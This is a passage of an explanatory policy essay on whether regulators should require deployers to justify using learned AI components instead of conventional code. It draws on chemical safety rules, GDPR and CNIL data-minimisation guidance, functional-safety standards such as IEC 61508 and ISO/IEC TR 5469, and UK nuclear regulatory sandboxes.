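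In the warehouse, the scanner and the camera are both active measures. A fence would be passive, and moving the walkway so that nobody crosses the truck's route would be inherently safer. A chemical engineer would probably raise those options before comparing the scanner with the camera. Deployers who are required only to compare learned components with conventional code could miss the best alternative, which may contain no software.

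The EPA estimates that evaluating safer technologies costs $18.5 million a year, assessing whether they are practicable costs $27 million, and adopting them costs $168.7 million, nearly four-fifths of the combined total. These figures come from very expensive industrial plants, but they suggest that studying alternatives can be cheap compared with switching to them.

The EPA now argues that the benefits don't justify the cost. Accidents at the 662 facilities cost an average of about $278 million a year from 2014 to 2023. The three requirements together would cost about $209 million a year at those facilities, so they would have to prevent about 75% of accident costs to pay for themselves. The agency knows of no data suggesting that they would prevent that much.

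That calculation is weakest for rare disasters. The EPA acknowledges that its accident costs leave out some kinds of damage, and ten years of records may contain no example of the worst release a plant could have. The EPA also notes that at least 72% of the facilities had no reportable accident in five years, and infers that most already manage their risks well. But five years without a reportable accident is weak evidence about a release that might happen once in a century, just as failure-free tests are weak evidence about rare software failures.

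A stronger objection is that changing a process can introduce new hazards, which the analysis may not reveal. A replacement chemical may be less toxic but more flammable. Similarly, a warehouse that replaced its camera with a flat laser scanner could detect people the camera missed, but fail to detect workers who lean into the truck's path above the scanner's plane. The comparison therefore has to cover all the ways each option can fail, not just the fault that prompted it.

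New Jersey has had similar requirements for years, and the EPA has drawn different conclusions from its record. In 2019 the agency compared accident rates and concluded that the rules did not help. In 2022 it decided that the relevant industries in New Jersey had too few accidents, zero to two a year, to support any conclusion. The second reading is more convincing, because one accident more or less could double or halve the rate.

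The federal requirement to analyze alternatives has produced almost no evidence because it keeps changing before it takes effect. The EPA adopted it in 2017, rescinded it in 2019 and brought back an expanded version in 2024. The EPA's *Risk Management Program Safer Communities by Chemical Accident Prevention Final Rule* notes that most of the 2017 rule's key provisions never went into effect. Plants have until May 10, 2027, to comply with the 2024 version.

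In February 2026 EPA proposed removing the requirement for existing plants and keeping only an initial evaluation for new processes, according to its *Fact Sheet*. Comments closed in April, and the 2026 rulemaking agenda on the Office of Management and Budget's site lists the change at the proposal stage. Lawsuits over the successive versions of the rule are mostly dormant, according to Sidley's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026). Critics object that serious accidents still happen. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Trump Administration Weakens Safeguards, Putting Millions of People at Risk* (2026) argues that the rollback endangers workers, first responders and people who live near the plants.

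Even the EPA accepts in its proposal that examining safer alternatives has value, and the proposal's exception for new processes also makes sense for learned components. A deployer can compare a scanner with a camera at little cost before buying either, but replacing a fleet of cameras means paying for a second set of equipment.

### Planning without a duty to act

The EPA also argues that assessing whether an alternative is practicable, with no duty to adopt it, is paperwork that would probably not improve safety. Massachusetts has tested a similar requirement. Its Toxics Use Reduction Act of 1989 requires companies that use large quantities of listed chemicals to report their use every year and regularly prepare a plan for reducing it. The plan covers the technical and financial case for each option, and a certified planner has to approve it, but the company does not have to carry it out.

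According to the state's figures, toxic chemical use by a consistent group of companies fell by about 40% between 1990 and 2005, after adjusting for changes in production. Releases to the environment fell by about 90%. Some managers apparently found they were paying for chemicals they did not need, and acted on it without being ordered to.

The law did not cause all of that. Federal rules on air pollution tightened over the same years, and an international treaty phased out several common solvents because they damaged the ozone layer. Companies in states without a planning law also cut their releases.

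Bennear (2007) dealt with much of this problem in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* by comparing just over 31,000 manufacturing plants across states, 14 of which had adopted planning requirements of this general kind. Plants subject to these requirements reduced their toxic releases by more than other plants did. States that pass such laws may differ in other ways, but this is considerably better evidence than a falling trend in one state.

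It is also some of the best evidence available for a mild duty to justify learned components, because it suggests that organisations sometimes change course after comparing alternatives, even when they don't have to. A warehouse may have less incentive to change, though. A factory that uses less solvent saves money immediately, whereas a deployer that gives up a learned component may save nothing and lose some performance.

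### France's test for frugal AI

AFNOR SPEC 2314, which France's standards body published in June 2024, applies the idea directly to AI. It sets out how to measure and reduce the environmental impact of AI services. AFNOR wrote it with Ecolab, a unit of the French government's sustainable-development commission. According to Ecolab's *Digital ecological footprint*, more than a hundred people from industry, government, research and campaign groups took part.

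The official summary, Ecolab's *General framework for frugal AI*, gives three conditions for a service to count as frugal. Someone must have shown that an AI system is needed instead of a less energy-intensive solution that meets the same objective. The organisations that build, provide and buy the service must follow good environmental practice. They must also have examined whether its uses are compatible with the planet's ecological limits.

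The summary also recommends that an organisation planning a project question whether the need is real and describe how people will use the service. The organisation should then list all the possible solutions, including ones without AI and ones that already exist, and evaluate the environmental impact of each over its whole life.

This is close to a duty to show that conventional code cannot do the job, but it is voluntary. A service that fails the test can still be sold, but its supplier should not describe it as frugal. Ecolab's *Engagement Kit for Frugal Artificial Intelligence Within Your Organisation* (2025) asks organisations to question the need for AI before any deployment, but its good practices are also voluntary.

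The energy test is simpler than a safety test because energy use is fairly easy to measure and compare. It can also favour the learned component. ECMWF's learned weather model uses far less energy per forecast than physics-based models, so unless training it used an enormous amount, the conventional model would be harder to justify.

Some of the framework's advice would be wrong for a safety-relevant function. The kit tells organisations to choose a level of performance that matches the need "without exceeding it", and it ranks limits on resources above performance. That is sensible for a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours. But if a slightly larger network would detect more of the people in front of a truck, most safety engineers would want it, even if the smaller one met the minimum requirement.

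### What carries over to software

Much of a chemical's danger is known in advance because its toxicity is the same at every plant, though exposure varies. Chemical law can therefore begin with a list of hazardous substances. The EPA, for example, describes hydrogen fluoride as lethal at 30 parts per million, and its accident-prevention programme applies to any process that uses more than 1,000 pounds of it.

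No such table is possible for neural networks, because the same network can be dangerous in one use and harmless in another, and its number of parameters doesn't indicate which. A regulator would have to list uses, such as stopping a machine when a person approaches, and judge each learned component in its use, much as data-protection law's necessity test does for personal data. NEPA's excluded categories are a better model than REACH's list of substances, because they sort actions by their likely effects.

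Substitution also achieves less in software. A water-treatment plant that replaces chlorine gas with a safer disinfectant can no longer have a chlorine leak, but a warehouse that replaces a truck's neural network with conventional code still has a heavy truck moving among people. The new code may be easier to check, but it won't necessarily detect people more reliably. The presumption against a dangerous chemical rests on a hazard that disappears with the chemical, so a presumption against learned components would need a separate argument, based on the weaker evidence about them.

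The rule on doubt in *Sweden v Commission* transfers more easily, at least in form. Someone has to bear the risk that a comparison is inconclusive, and REACH puts it on the company that wants to use the substance. But that case began with strong evidence that the lead chromate pigments were harmful. Applying the same rule to a camera network that might be safer than the scanner could keep the better device out of use just because nobody had finished testing it.

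REACH authorisations also have a review date, and a company that wants to continue past it has to look at the alternatives again. Review dates would suit software even better than chemicals, because software alternatives can improve faster. A five-year review would have given a deployer who justified the ACAS Xu hybrid in 2021 a reason to look for the conventional method that has since surpassed it.

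## Data protection: when a method that needs less data must be preferred

European data-protection law allows organisations to use personal data only as far as they need it for a particular purpose. Based on that rule, France's regulator, CNIL, has stated a preference for methods that do not use machine learning.

### What courts count as necessary

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers personal data, which is information about an identifiable person. Its principle of data minimisation limits this data to what is adequate, relevant and necessary for a stated purpose. An organisation also needs a legal ground for using the data, and every ground except consent requires the use to be necessary for something, such as performing a contract.

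Companies that train AI often rely on legitimate interest as their legal basis for using personal data. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a consultation draft from the board of European data-protection regulators, sets out three conditions for this. The company must have a legitimate interest, it must need the personal data to pursue that interest, and the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh that interest.

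The EU's Court of Justice explained when processing personal data is necessary in *Huber* (2008), under the law that preceded the GDPR. Heinz Huber, an Austrian living in Germany, objected to a central register that held data on foreign residents but not on Germans. The court held that statistics did not justify keeping records on named people, because anonymous data would do. Germany could use the register to apply residence law, but only if it contained no more data than that task needed and centralising the data made the authorities more effective. Under *Huber*, a more intrusive method can therefore be necessary if it works better.

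*Mousse* (2025) concerned SNCF Connect, which sells French train tickets online and made every customer choose between "Monsieur" and "Madame". According to the CJEU's *GDPR and rail transport* (2025), the company wanted the title to personalise its messages. The court found that a contract for a train journey does not depend on such personalisation. The company could address customers in generic terms, a "workable and less intrusive solution".

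A generic greeting can't personalise a message by gender, as a title can. The judges still favoured it because they considered whether it served the train journey, not the company's marketing. Here the court decided which purpose counted, whereas in the American case about Toledo's airport the agency largely adopted the applicant's purpose. A company that relies on legitimate interest can name marketing as its aim, but it must have told customers so and may use only the data that are strictly necessary.

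France's Council of State then applied the ruling. According to Particle News' *France's Council of State prohibits mandatory use of Mr or Ms*, a passenger's gender may matter for a women-only sleeper compartment, but that can't justify asking everyone who books a ticket. By the same reasoning, if only a camera works in one warehouse aisle, that would not justify putting cameras in every aisle.

For the warehouse truck, the test seems to favour the scanner. A camera that films recognisable workers processes personal data even if it deletes each frame within a second, whereas a laser outline of a worker's shins normally doesn't identify anyone. If the scanner stops the truck in time for everyone, the warehouse will find it hard to show that it needs the camera.

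### CNIL's preference for methods without machine learning

*Taking into account data protection when designing the system* (2024), a guidance sheet from the regulator CNIL, tells developers to prefer the technique that needs the least personal data when several achieve the same result. Machine learning generally needs a lot of data, so developers must justify using it. If a method without machine learning "serves the objectives pursued, it must be preferred". Developers must also justify using deep learning, which relies on neural networks with many layers, and its use "should therefore not be systematic".

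This is close to a strict duty to use conventional code unless it cannot do the job. However, the sheet's own example is less strict, because the techniques it lists for analysing the meaning of a text (a neural network, a forest of decision trees or a clustering algorithm) are all forms of machine learning. A developer who followed the example would end up with a simpler learned component, as Rudin recommends, and might never consider written rules.

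Before comparing techniques, the developer has to specify what the system should produce, where people will use it, which uses are excluded and what performance is acceptable. The developer can measure performance by computing time, feedback from people or a score such as F1. CNIL then suggests several kinds of evidence for the comparison, some much more useful than others.

A review of the scientific literature takes little effort, but it only finds methods that somebody has tried and published. The developer can also find unfamiliar alternatives by looking at professional practice, which can mean reading code that other organisations have released or asking specialists at conferences, in forums and through online competitions. Professional practice is weaker evidence that a method is necessary, because a whole industry can use neural networks out of habit.

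Building prototypes of several architectures and comparing their results is more convincing, since it tests them on the developer's own task. But developers may have to collect the data before they can tell whether they need it. Respondents to CNIL's consultation on the guidance raised this problem, noting that it can be hard to choose an architecture before testing it. CNIL recommends a small pilot study, which can use fictitious, synthetic or anonymised data, or personal data that the developer has collected lawfully. For the truck, recording a few dozen volunteers walking through one aisle might be enough to rule out the worst options, though it would provide far too little data to demonstrate a low miss rate.

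The last comparison is between an existing pre-trained model and one that the developer trains. It can show that nobody needs to collect a new set of images, but it cannot show whether the task needs machine learning, because both models are learned components.

Only a prototype without machine learning would test CNIL's preference directly, and the sheet does not require the developer to build one.

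### How binding the preference is

CNIL's *Public consultation* (2024), a summary of 43 responses and the regulator's replies, explains that developers may depart from the guidance's recommendations if they can justify their choices. CNIL uses "must" for obligations that the law already imposes and softer wording for advice on how to meet them. The sentence about preferring methods without machine learning contains a "must", so CNIL apparently regards that preference as a GDPR requirement, while the list of evidence is only advice.

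A court might read the GDPR differently from CNIL. CNIL rejected the complaint about train tickets in 2021, and the courts later found that it had been too lenient. It could also have been too strict about machine learning.

CNIL's wording has also varied. Its *AI system development* (2026), a shorter summary of its recommendations, tells developers to choose the technique that needs the least personal data to achieve the desired result or a result "of the same order". It repeats that deep learning should not be used systematically but leaves out the sentence about preferring methods without machine learning.

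These recommendations cover the development of AI systems and not their deployment, so they apply mostly to the company that trains the network. A customer can also become responsible for the training data, depending on what it orders. If the warehouse asks for something that stops the truck when a person is in the way and leaves the design to the supplier, the supplier is responsible for the data, but if the warehouse also dictates the technique, the warehouse is responsible instead. A deployer could therefore avoid having to justify machine learning by not asking how the product works, and a duty to justify should not encourage that. Data minimisation applies to deployment as well, so the warehouse still has to justify filming its staff once the camera is running.

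### Changes to the GDPR

The European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. One new article would allow organisations to rely on legitimate interest when they use personal data to develop or operate AI. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, explicitly opposed the article in a draft of 15 April, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. But the negotiating position announced on 21 October in the Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026) includes the article as Article 88bis.

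Commentators disagree about how much the article would change. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, points out that AI companies often rely on legitimate interest already and that the article would settle whether they may. noyb, the privacy group founded by Max Schrems, is far more alarmed and argues in *AI* (2026) that companies could use almost any personal data "in the context of AI" without having to add any real safeguards.

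The article is not yet law. The European Parliament must adopt its own position before the two institutions can negotiate, and Cornelißen reported that this was likely in February 2027. That date now looks optimistic. *Digital Omnibus*, published in December 2026 by the Swedish employers' organisation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that the Parliament has paused its talks over a split within its largest political group.

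CNIL's preference would probably remain even if the article passes, because the preference is based on data minimisation and the article concerns the legal ground for using data. But a company with a clear right to train on personal data would have less reason to look for a method that doesn't need it.

### Impact assessments in Britain and California

The GDPR requires an organisation that plans a high-risk use of personal data to first carry out a data protection impact assessment, which examines the effects on the people concerned. European regulators use nine criteria to identify such uses, and meeting two normally makes an assessment mandatory. One criterion is innovative use of technology. CNIL's *Carrying out a data protection impact assessment if necessary* (2024) lists deep learning as an example but excludes AI techniques that have been tested in real conditions for several years.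 So a developer who picks deep learning may already meet one of the two criteria.

The UK data-protection regulator's *Guidance on AI and Data Protection* advises organisations to record, as part of the assessment, any less risky alternatives that would achieve the same purpose and why they did not choose them. This is a mild duty, but it is broader than CNIL's rule in one respect, because "less risky" can include a lower chance of injuring someone as well as using less data.

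California's risk-assessment rules took effect in January 2026 and cover uses such as automated decisions about jobs and loans. Businesses must identify the minimum personal information they need and weigh the benefits of using it against the harms. The rules do not expressly require them to compare AI with a method that doesn't use AI. A business could therefore show that its neural network uses no more data than a neural network needs, without considering whether it needs a neural network.

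### Where privacy and safety come apart

A neural network that controls a pressure valve learns from temperatures and flow rates. These are not personal data, so the GDPR does not apply, even if an explosion could kill many people. The definition of personal data therefore determines which systems the test can apply to. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the Commission wanted to narrow the definition, but member states refused.

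Where the law does apply, it compares methods by the data they use, not by how the software was produced. If a camera supplier replaced its neural network with thousands of hand-written rules about outlines, the camera would still film the same workers. The supplier would no longer need training images of real people, but it could also avoid using them by training the network entirely on computer-generated people. The test can even favour the learned component, since a network that finds people in laser measurements may be much less intrusive than hand-written rules applied to video.

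The comparison also does not account for how often each method fails, unless the developer writes that into the objective. Suppose a conventional detector misses 20 people in every 1,000 and a neural network misses 5. Many developers would call their detection rates, 98% and 99.5%, results of the same order, and so should use the conventional detector, although it misses four times as many people. The conventional detector would also be preferred if the stated objective were to detect at least 98% of people, because both methods meet it, but only the network would meet an objective of 99%. CNIL confirmed in its consultation that minimisation has no explicit threshold, and its guidance does not specify how much performance a developer should give up for privacy.

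This does not force anyone to accept a worse safety function. A developer can set a demanding objective, and *Huber* supports using more data where that makes the task more effective. But the GDPR was not designed to determine how many people a system may miss, so that limit has to come from elsewhere.

Collecting less data can also make a system worse for particular groups, or hide that it is worse. Suppose 1 worker in 100 uses a wheelchair. A test of 30,000 independent encounters would include about 300 wheelchair users. If the network missed none of them, the developer could claim with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1 wheelchair user in 100. A developer who wanted to film fewer people might cut the test to 3,000 encounters. If the network missed no one, the developer could still claim, with the same confidence, a miss rate below 1 in 1,000 for workers overall, but only below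 about 1 in 10 for wheelchair users, because the test would include only about 30 of them.

CNIL accepts the need for a representative dataset as a reason to collect more data, and its advice on impact assessments lists poorer performance for some categories of people as a risk. CNIL also stresses that minimisation does not prohibit very large datasets. The developer in this example could deliberately film 300 wheelchair users instead of filming 30,000 workers and hoping that enough of them use wheelchairs.

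It can be difficult to decide how much data is useful. CNIL's *AI: ensuring GDPR compliance* describes a drug company that wanted the records of all active patients at several medical centres for a study of prostate cancer. The request included hundreds of millions of records from people without the disease, including women. The company had a scientific reason, since a classifier needs examples of healthy people, but CNIL refused the request as disproportionate and unnecessary for building an effective system. The refusal is easy to accept for the women's records but less obviously right for those of older men with other prostate conditions, whom a poorly trained classifier might be most likely to misdiagnose.

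To find out whether the truck's network misses wheelchair users more often, the developer also has to record who uses a wheelchair. That can reveal information about health, which the GDPR protects more strictly than most personal data. A developer who doesn't collect this information will have a less intrusive test, but won't know whether the truck stops for wheelchair users.

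## Safety standards and regulators that ask why AI is used

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with equipment that has to detect a danger and act on it. It usually covers how many people a protective system may fail to detect. Its general standard is IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission first published in 1998 and revised in 2010. Railways, process plants and machinery have their own standards, most of them based on IEC 61508. The software part of the 2010 edition contains a one-line entry on AI that is closer to a requirement to justify using it than to a ban, although some engineers treat it as a ban.

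### How reliable a safety function has to be

The four safety integrity levels, or SILs, come from IEC 61508. Lundteigen (2026) explains how engineers choose the level in *Functional Safety*, a set of university lecture notes. They estimate how often a dangerous situation will arise and how often an accident would be acceptable, and the safety function must be reliable enough to keep accidents within that acceptable rate. Suppose the pressure in a tank rises too far once every two years, and the operator will accept one rupture in 400 years. The automatic shutdown may then fail at most once in every 200 times it is needed, which puts it in SIL 2.

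| Level | Needed less than once a year: chance of failing when needed | Needed more often or all the time: rate of dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 per 100,000 to 1 million hours |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 per 1 million to 10 million hours |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 per 10 million to 100 million hours |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 per 100 million to 1 billion hours |

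A warehouse truck operates around people all day, so the right-hand column applies to it. Even SIL 1 allows only one dangerous failure in roughly 11 to 114 years of continuous running. Some industries refuse to use SIL 4 because they consider it unrealistic, but many railway signalling functions meet it.

The level also determines how engineers have to work. For each stage of software development, the standard lists techniques and rates each one for each SIL, from "highly recommended" to "not recommended". For example, a programming language that lets tools check the code for common errors is highly recommended at all four levels.

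### What "not recommended" requires

According to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices, the standard's entry on AI rates it "not recommended" above SIL 1 and makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1. Lundteigen goes further, writing that the 2010 edition does not permit AI at all.

That is too strong, because a designer may still use a technique marked "not recommended". The designer should set out the rationale during safety planning and agree it with the assessor, who checks the project against the standard. Omron, which makes industrial controls, describes a similar rule for the hardware part of IEC 61508. The same label appears in the standard's rules on how independent an assessor must be. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), a guide for assessors,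 explains that anyone who chooses less independence than recommended should also detail the reasons.

The rationale has to refer to an annex that lists the properties good safety software should have. Lundteigen identifies four that are difficult to achieve with AI: a correct specification, freedom from built-in design faults, simplicity and predictable behaviour. The annex also sets out three grades of rigour for showing that software has each property. According to the 61508 Association, the lowest grade covers evidence such as field trials and tests that rely on the tester's judgement. The middle grade requires objective criteria, such as a measure of test coverage, and the highest requires systematic reasoning, such as a formal proof. The annex's informal guidance is to use the lowest grade for SIL 1 and 2, the middle grade where available for SIL 3, and the highest available for SIL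 4.

So at SIL 2, the designer of a neural network that detects people in camera images could at least begin to write this rationale, using field trials and well-chosen test images. At SIL 4, the designer would need something like a proof that the network detects people, which nobody can write. The designer would also have to explain why the project left out any highly recommended technique, and several of those techniques make little sense for trained weights.

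These requirements do oblige the designer to give reasons that a second person must accept, but the reasons concern whether the network is good enough. A designer can satisfy the assessor without considering a scanner, and the warehouse that later buys the camera takes no part in the discussion. The label also has no effect at SIL 1, the level Invanta announced for its camera sensor.

### Which AI the entry covers

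The entry's full title is "artificial intelligence – fault correction". Part 7 of the standard describes this as the use of systems that forecast and correct faults and help supervise a plant, using rules that engineers might derive directly from the specification. Analog Devices sees some hope for AI in the description of such support as very efficient when it runs in a separate channel of the system.

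Rules derived from a specification are conventional code. Read literally, the entry therefore discourages an old-fashioned expert system for diagnosing faults, even though engineers could inspect it line by line. It may not apply to a neural network that looks for people. An assessor would probably apply it to the network anyway, because the network lacks most of the properties in the annex, but a supplier could reasonably dispute that. A rule-maker who wants to require deployers to justify learned components should therefore define them by how they get their behaviour and avoid the term "AI".

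Critics of such a duty can also point to the history of the standard. Until the 1980s, engineers built the logic of safety systems from electrical relays. Lundteigen recounts that many of them objected when programmable controllers arrived, saying software was less transparent than wiring, its faults could stay hidden for years, people could change it too easily and nobody had agreed how to develop it safely. IEC 61508 was part of the industry's answer to these objections, which are close to today's complaints about neural networks.

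The parallel is fair on the last complaint, since agreed methods for developing learned components may yet emerge. It is weaker on transparency, because engineers who replaced relays with a program could still write down what the program had to do.

A new edition could change the entry, but Lundteigen's notes, revised in July 2026, still describe the 2010 edition as current.

EN 50128, a European railway software standard, used similar labels and marked AI for fault correction "not recommended" at all four levels. EN 50716 replaced it in 2023, and a draft amendment to EN 50716 followed in 2026.

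### Sorting AI by what it is used for

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a technical report in 2024, ISO/IEC TR 5469, to help engineers with AI that existing standards do not cover. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces it in full as an Indian standard. The report gives an example scheme that sorts AI by how well engineers can assure it and by how it is used.

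The first defines three classes of technology. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology with existing safety standards. Class II needs extra methods, such as additional testing, to make up for what those standards miss. For Class III, no known set of methods reduces the risk enough. One product can contain technology from several classes. The ordinary software libraries that do a network's arithmetic may be Class I, while the trained network they run is more likely to be Class II or III.

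The second gives six usage levels, which the warehouse can illustrate.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible warehouse example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Can make decisions for a safety function | A camera network stops the truck |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but cannot make its decisions | A network checks whether the scanner's window is dirty |
| B1 | Used only in development, but can shape the function's decisions | An AI searches for a better stop rule |
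| B2 | Used only in development, and cannot shape those decisions | An AI suggests test cases |
| C | Outside the safety function, but affects it indirectly | A network slows the truck early, so the scanner has to stop it less often |
| D | Kept separate, with no effect on safety | A network counts pallets |

At level D, existing standards are enough for every class. At every other level, Class II needs extra requirements and Class III has no accepted route. The scheme also allows AI that keeps learning during use only at level D.

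An engineer who follows this scheme never has to explain why the system contains AI, but the scheme gives them a strong reason to move the AI to a less critical role. If the camera network stops the truck by itself, it belongs at A1 and its developer needs a convincing set of extra methods. Adding a scanner that can stop the truck in time on its own moves the same network to level C, where its failure would matter much less. The scheme therefore favours hybrid designs, provided the scanner is good enough.

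Ladkin objects that the report's picture of AI is too narrow. The report typically describes an AI system as a model that contains knowledge and an algorithm that uses the model, and it treats the algorithm as something like a software library, with no safety role of its own. This description does not fit the adaptive flight controls NASA has tested since the 1990s. On one aircraft, an MD-11, a neural network translated the pilot's ordinary commands into changes in engine thrust, so the crew could fly without the usual control surfaces. The network was part of the controller, so a wrong output could have endangered the aircraft directly, and there was no separate algorithm to inspect.

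The objection matters for learned controllers, but less for the warehouse camera, whose network does roughly what the report describes. NASA's network also kept learning in flight, so the usage table would have excluded it anyway. Ladkin also complains that the report defines neither "model" nor "algorithm". The published text does define "AI model", in very general terms, but not "algorithm".

TR 5469 contains no requirements, though Ladkin notes that courts may consult such documents to learn what the profession regards as good practice. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a three-part technical specification covering requirements, guidance and examples. A specification can set requirements for an assessor to check, so suppliers of learned components would have more to rely on than a label and an argument.

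### British nuclear regulators: compare with traditional techniques

Of all safety regulators, those in the nuclear industry have said most clearly that using AI needs a reason. In 2023 the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the Environment Agency, which regulates radioactive waste and discharges in England, ran a regulatory sandbox, in which regulators and companies work through a proposal together before anyone applies for permission to use it. Their *Regulators’ Pioneer Fund (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology)* describes the two applications they examined. One was an AI system to help find defects in a plant's structures; human inspectors find about 90% of these defects. The other was a robot that handles highly radioactive material inside a sealed glovebox.

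The participants concluded that, where safety, security or the environment is at stake, the benefits of AI should be "clear and justified at the outset" and operators should compare them with those of more traditional techniques. British law already requires operators to make the case that risks are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) and that they are using the best available techniques to protect the environment, and this comparison would form part of that case.

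Because the finding is linked to ALARP, operators must do more than record a comparison. An operator whose own analysis shows that a conventional system would be safer, at a cost that is not grossly disproportionate, cannot record that result and buy the AI anyway. The same law can also favour AI. If the robot spared workers a substantial dose of radiation, an operator who kept using people might have to justify that choice.

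The sandbox group did not think anyone could yet put a reliability figure on an AI component. Where a failure could have significant consequences, it advised operators to assume the component will fail, by setting its probability of failure to 1.

If the robot's AI might push its arm into the glovebox wall at any time, the wall has to hold. The participants said the key change was to replace the glovebox with a containment strong enough to withstand any force the arm could exert in a fault. They also discussed using a weaker arm. With a strong enough containment, the AI's reliability matters much less for leaks, and the operator can justify the AI by its other benefits, such as keeping workers away from the material.

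The same assumption is harsher for the structural inspections. A network that finds 95% of defects would get no credit for any of them, so it could never replace an inspector who finds 90%. If applied consistently, the assumption biases the comparison with traditional techniques against the network wherever detection itself is the safety function. The regulators describe it as a conservative approach to use until there are better ways of measuring uncertainty.

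### What the 2026 sandbox added

A second sandbox made some progress towards measuring AI. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) covers applications from four nuclear operators, all using networks trained on labelled examples and then frozen. ONR found no fundamental reason the proposals would be incompatible with existing regulation. Like the first report, this one is not a formal regulatory position.

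It tells operators to compare the benefits and risks of AI with those of other options over the whole life of the system. That could favor a learned component that brings some extra risk while staff get used to it but reduces radiation exposure for the next 20 years. It could count against one that needs frequent retraining and new tests. ONR admits that there is often little real-world data for such comparisons because the technology is new.

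In the first application, a network examines X-ray images of welds and separates those with unacceptable defects from those it can clear. A radiographer then reviews every image in the first group but only a sample of the cleared ones. The target is the current industry standard, which is to detect 90% of unacceptable defects, shown at 95% confidence. A network that found 29 defects out of 29 would meet it, since a network that detected only 90% would have just under a 5% chance of finding them all. This test is far smaller than the 30,000 encounters needed to show that a camera misses fewer than one person in 10,000, but suitable examples are still scarce because well-made welds have so few defects.

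The developers trained and tested their models only on images of defects, so the test can show how many defects the models miss but not how often they would reject a good weld. Each rejection takes up a radiographer's time, so the estimated saving of about £20 million on a typical new power station depends on this unmeasured rate of false rejections.

The second pair of applications concerns radioactive waste. One network would estimate how runny a sludge is, to help an operator decide how far to fill a container. The other identifies particular items so that a plant can sort waste by how radioactive it is. The existing manual process, which combines careful inspection with a gamma-ray check, has not put any waste in the wrong category. The network currently detects about 80% of the items.

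The manual process is more accurate. The operators want the network because it could sort faster and spare people the work, and they intend to keep the record of zero errors by having a conventional gamma detector check the items the network identifies. But the network misses a fifth of the items, and if the detector examines only those the network identifies, a missed item could pass through unchecked.

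This is a useful example of a justification because it identifies a baseline the AI does not outperform and explains why the operator still wants to use the AI. ONR reports that the workshops also compared the AI with conventional solutions, but it does not give the results.

ONR places more responsibility on the customer than CNIL does. A nuclear operator may buy AI from a contractor, but it remains legally accountable for safety and needs enough expertise to judge the product and how it fails. Under CNIL's guidance, by contrast, a customer can avoid responsibility for training data by leaving the design to the supplier.

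### Industrial control: established technology first

In December 2025, CISA in the United States, ASD's ACSC in Australia and allied cyber-security agencies published guidance on AI in the systems that run power stations, water works and other critical infrastructure. They advise operators to assess whether AI is the most appropriate solution compared with other technologies, and to consider whether "an established capability meets their needs" before turning to something newer and more complex. They say the comparison should cover security, performance, complexity, cost and the effect on safety.

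The order of these questions helps because operators have to identify something the established option fails to do before they look at AI. If they began with an AI product, they could easily find benefits to list. But the guidance is voluntary and sets no penalty for skipping the first question.

The agencies come close to recommending a ban on language models. They say these systems "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control, because the systems can invent plausible but false information. This advice does not depend on a comparison with alternatives. The agencies are more flexible about other kinds of machine learning, although they advise operators to limit how far any AI actively controls equipment without a person involved.

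They also want operators to keep a way of running without AI. If an AI-enabled process fails, it should revert to traditional automation or manual control, and operators should set the performance and safety thresholds below which this happens. Staff need practice working without the AI, because they can lose the skill.

A fallback costs money, but it also lets a plant compare the AI with conventional control. The plant can run the conventional system for a month and see whether performance drops and by how much, which an operator who has removed that system can only guess. For a safety function, the plant could leave the conventional system in charge and record what the AI would have done, so that nobody depends on the AI during the test.

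The agencies' worked example omits the comparison they recommend. In it, a fictional company wants to reduce breakdowns of an industrial generator and sets targets for an AI tool that gives 30 days' warning of a failure: 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in the equipment's overall effectiveness. The example includes no alternative to the tool, such as more frequent inspections or an alarm that sounds when vibration exceeds a fixed limit.

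Those targets could make almost any improvement look like a success for AI. If the vibration alarm alone would have cut downtime by 20%, an AI tool that cut it by 25% would meet its target while adding only five percentage points. The example's stated goal is to "implement an AI-powered predictive maintenance solution", so a simple alarm would not meet it even if it prevented every breakdown. The review of Toledo's airport had the same flaw.

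The example also gives only one risk, that the company might replace equipment too early. It leaves out the opposite error, in which the tool classifies a generator as healthy and the generator then fails. An operator who copied the example would have a record with clear targets but no baseline and only one of these two risks.

### Aviation and machinery: more checks, but no reasons

European rules on aviation and machinery, by contrast, require extra assessment of learned components but do not require anyone to explain why conventional code would not be adequate.

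The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. The proposal, NPA 2025-07, deals mainly with systems that learn from data and either assist people or work alongside them. Developers would have to show, among other things, that they had managed the training data and the learning process properly, and they would need more evidence for more critical uses. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to fit these general specifications into the rules for each part of aviation. A developer who could produce the evidence would not have to show that a conventional program would have been worse.

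The EU's Machinery Regulation, which is due to apply from January 2027, is more relevant to the warehouse example. It always requires an outside body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Conventional devices for detecting people are on a separate, less strict list. Their manufacturers can assess them internally if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements, though many still pay for an outside certificate because customers expect one.

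The extra assessment works like a tax on learned safety components. If it costs €100,000, a supplier that sells 10,000 cameras has to add €10 to the price of each, while one that sells 100 has to add €1,000. Some warehouses will then choose the scanner because it is cheaper, without anyone having to write or read a justification.

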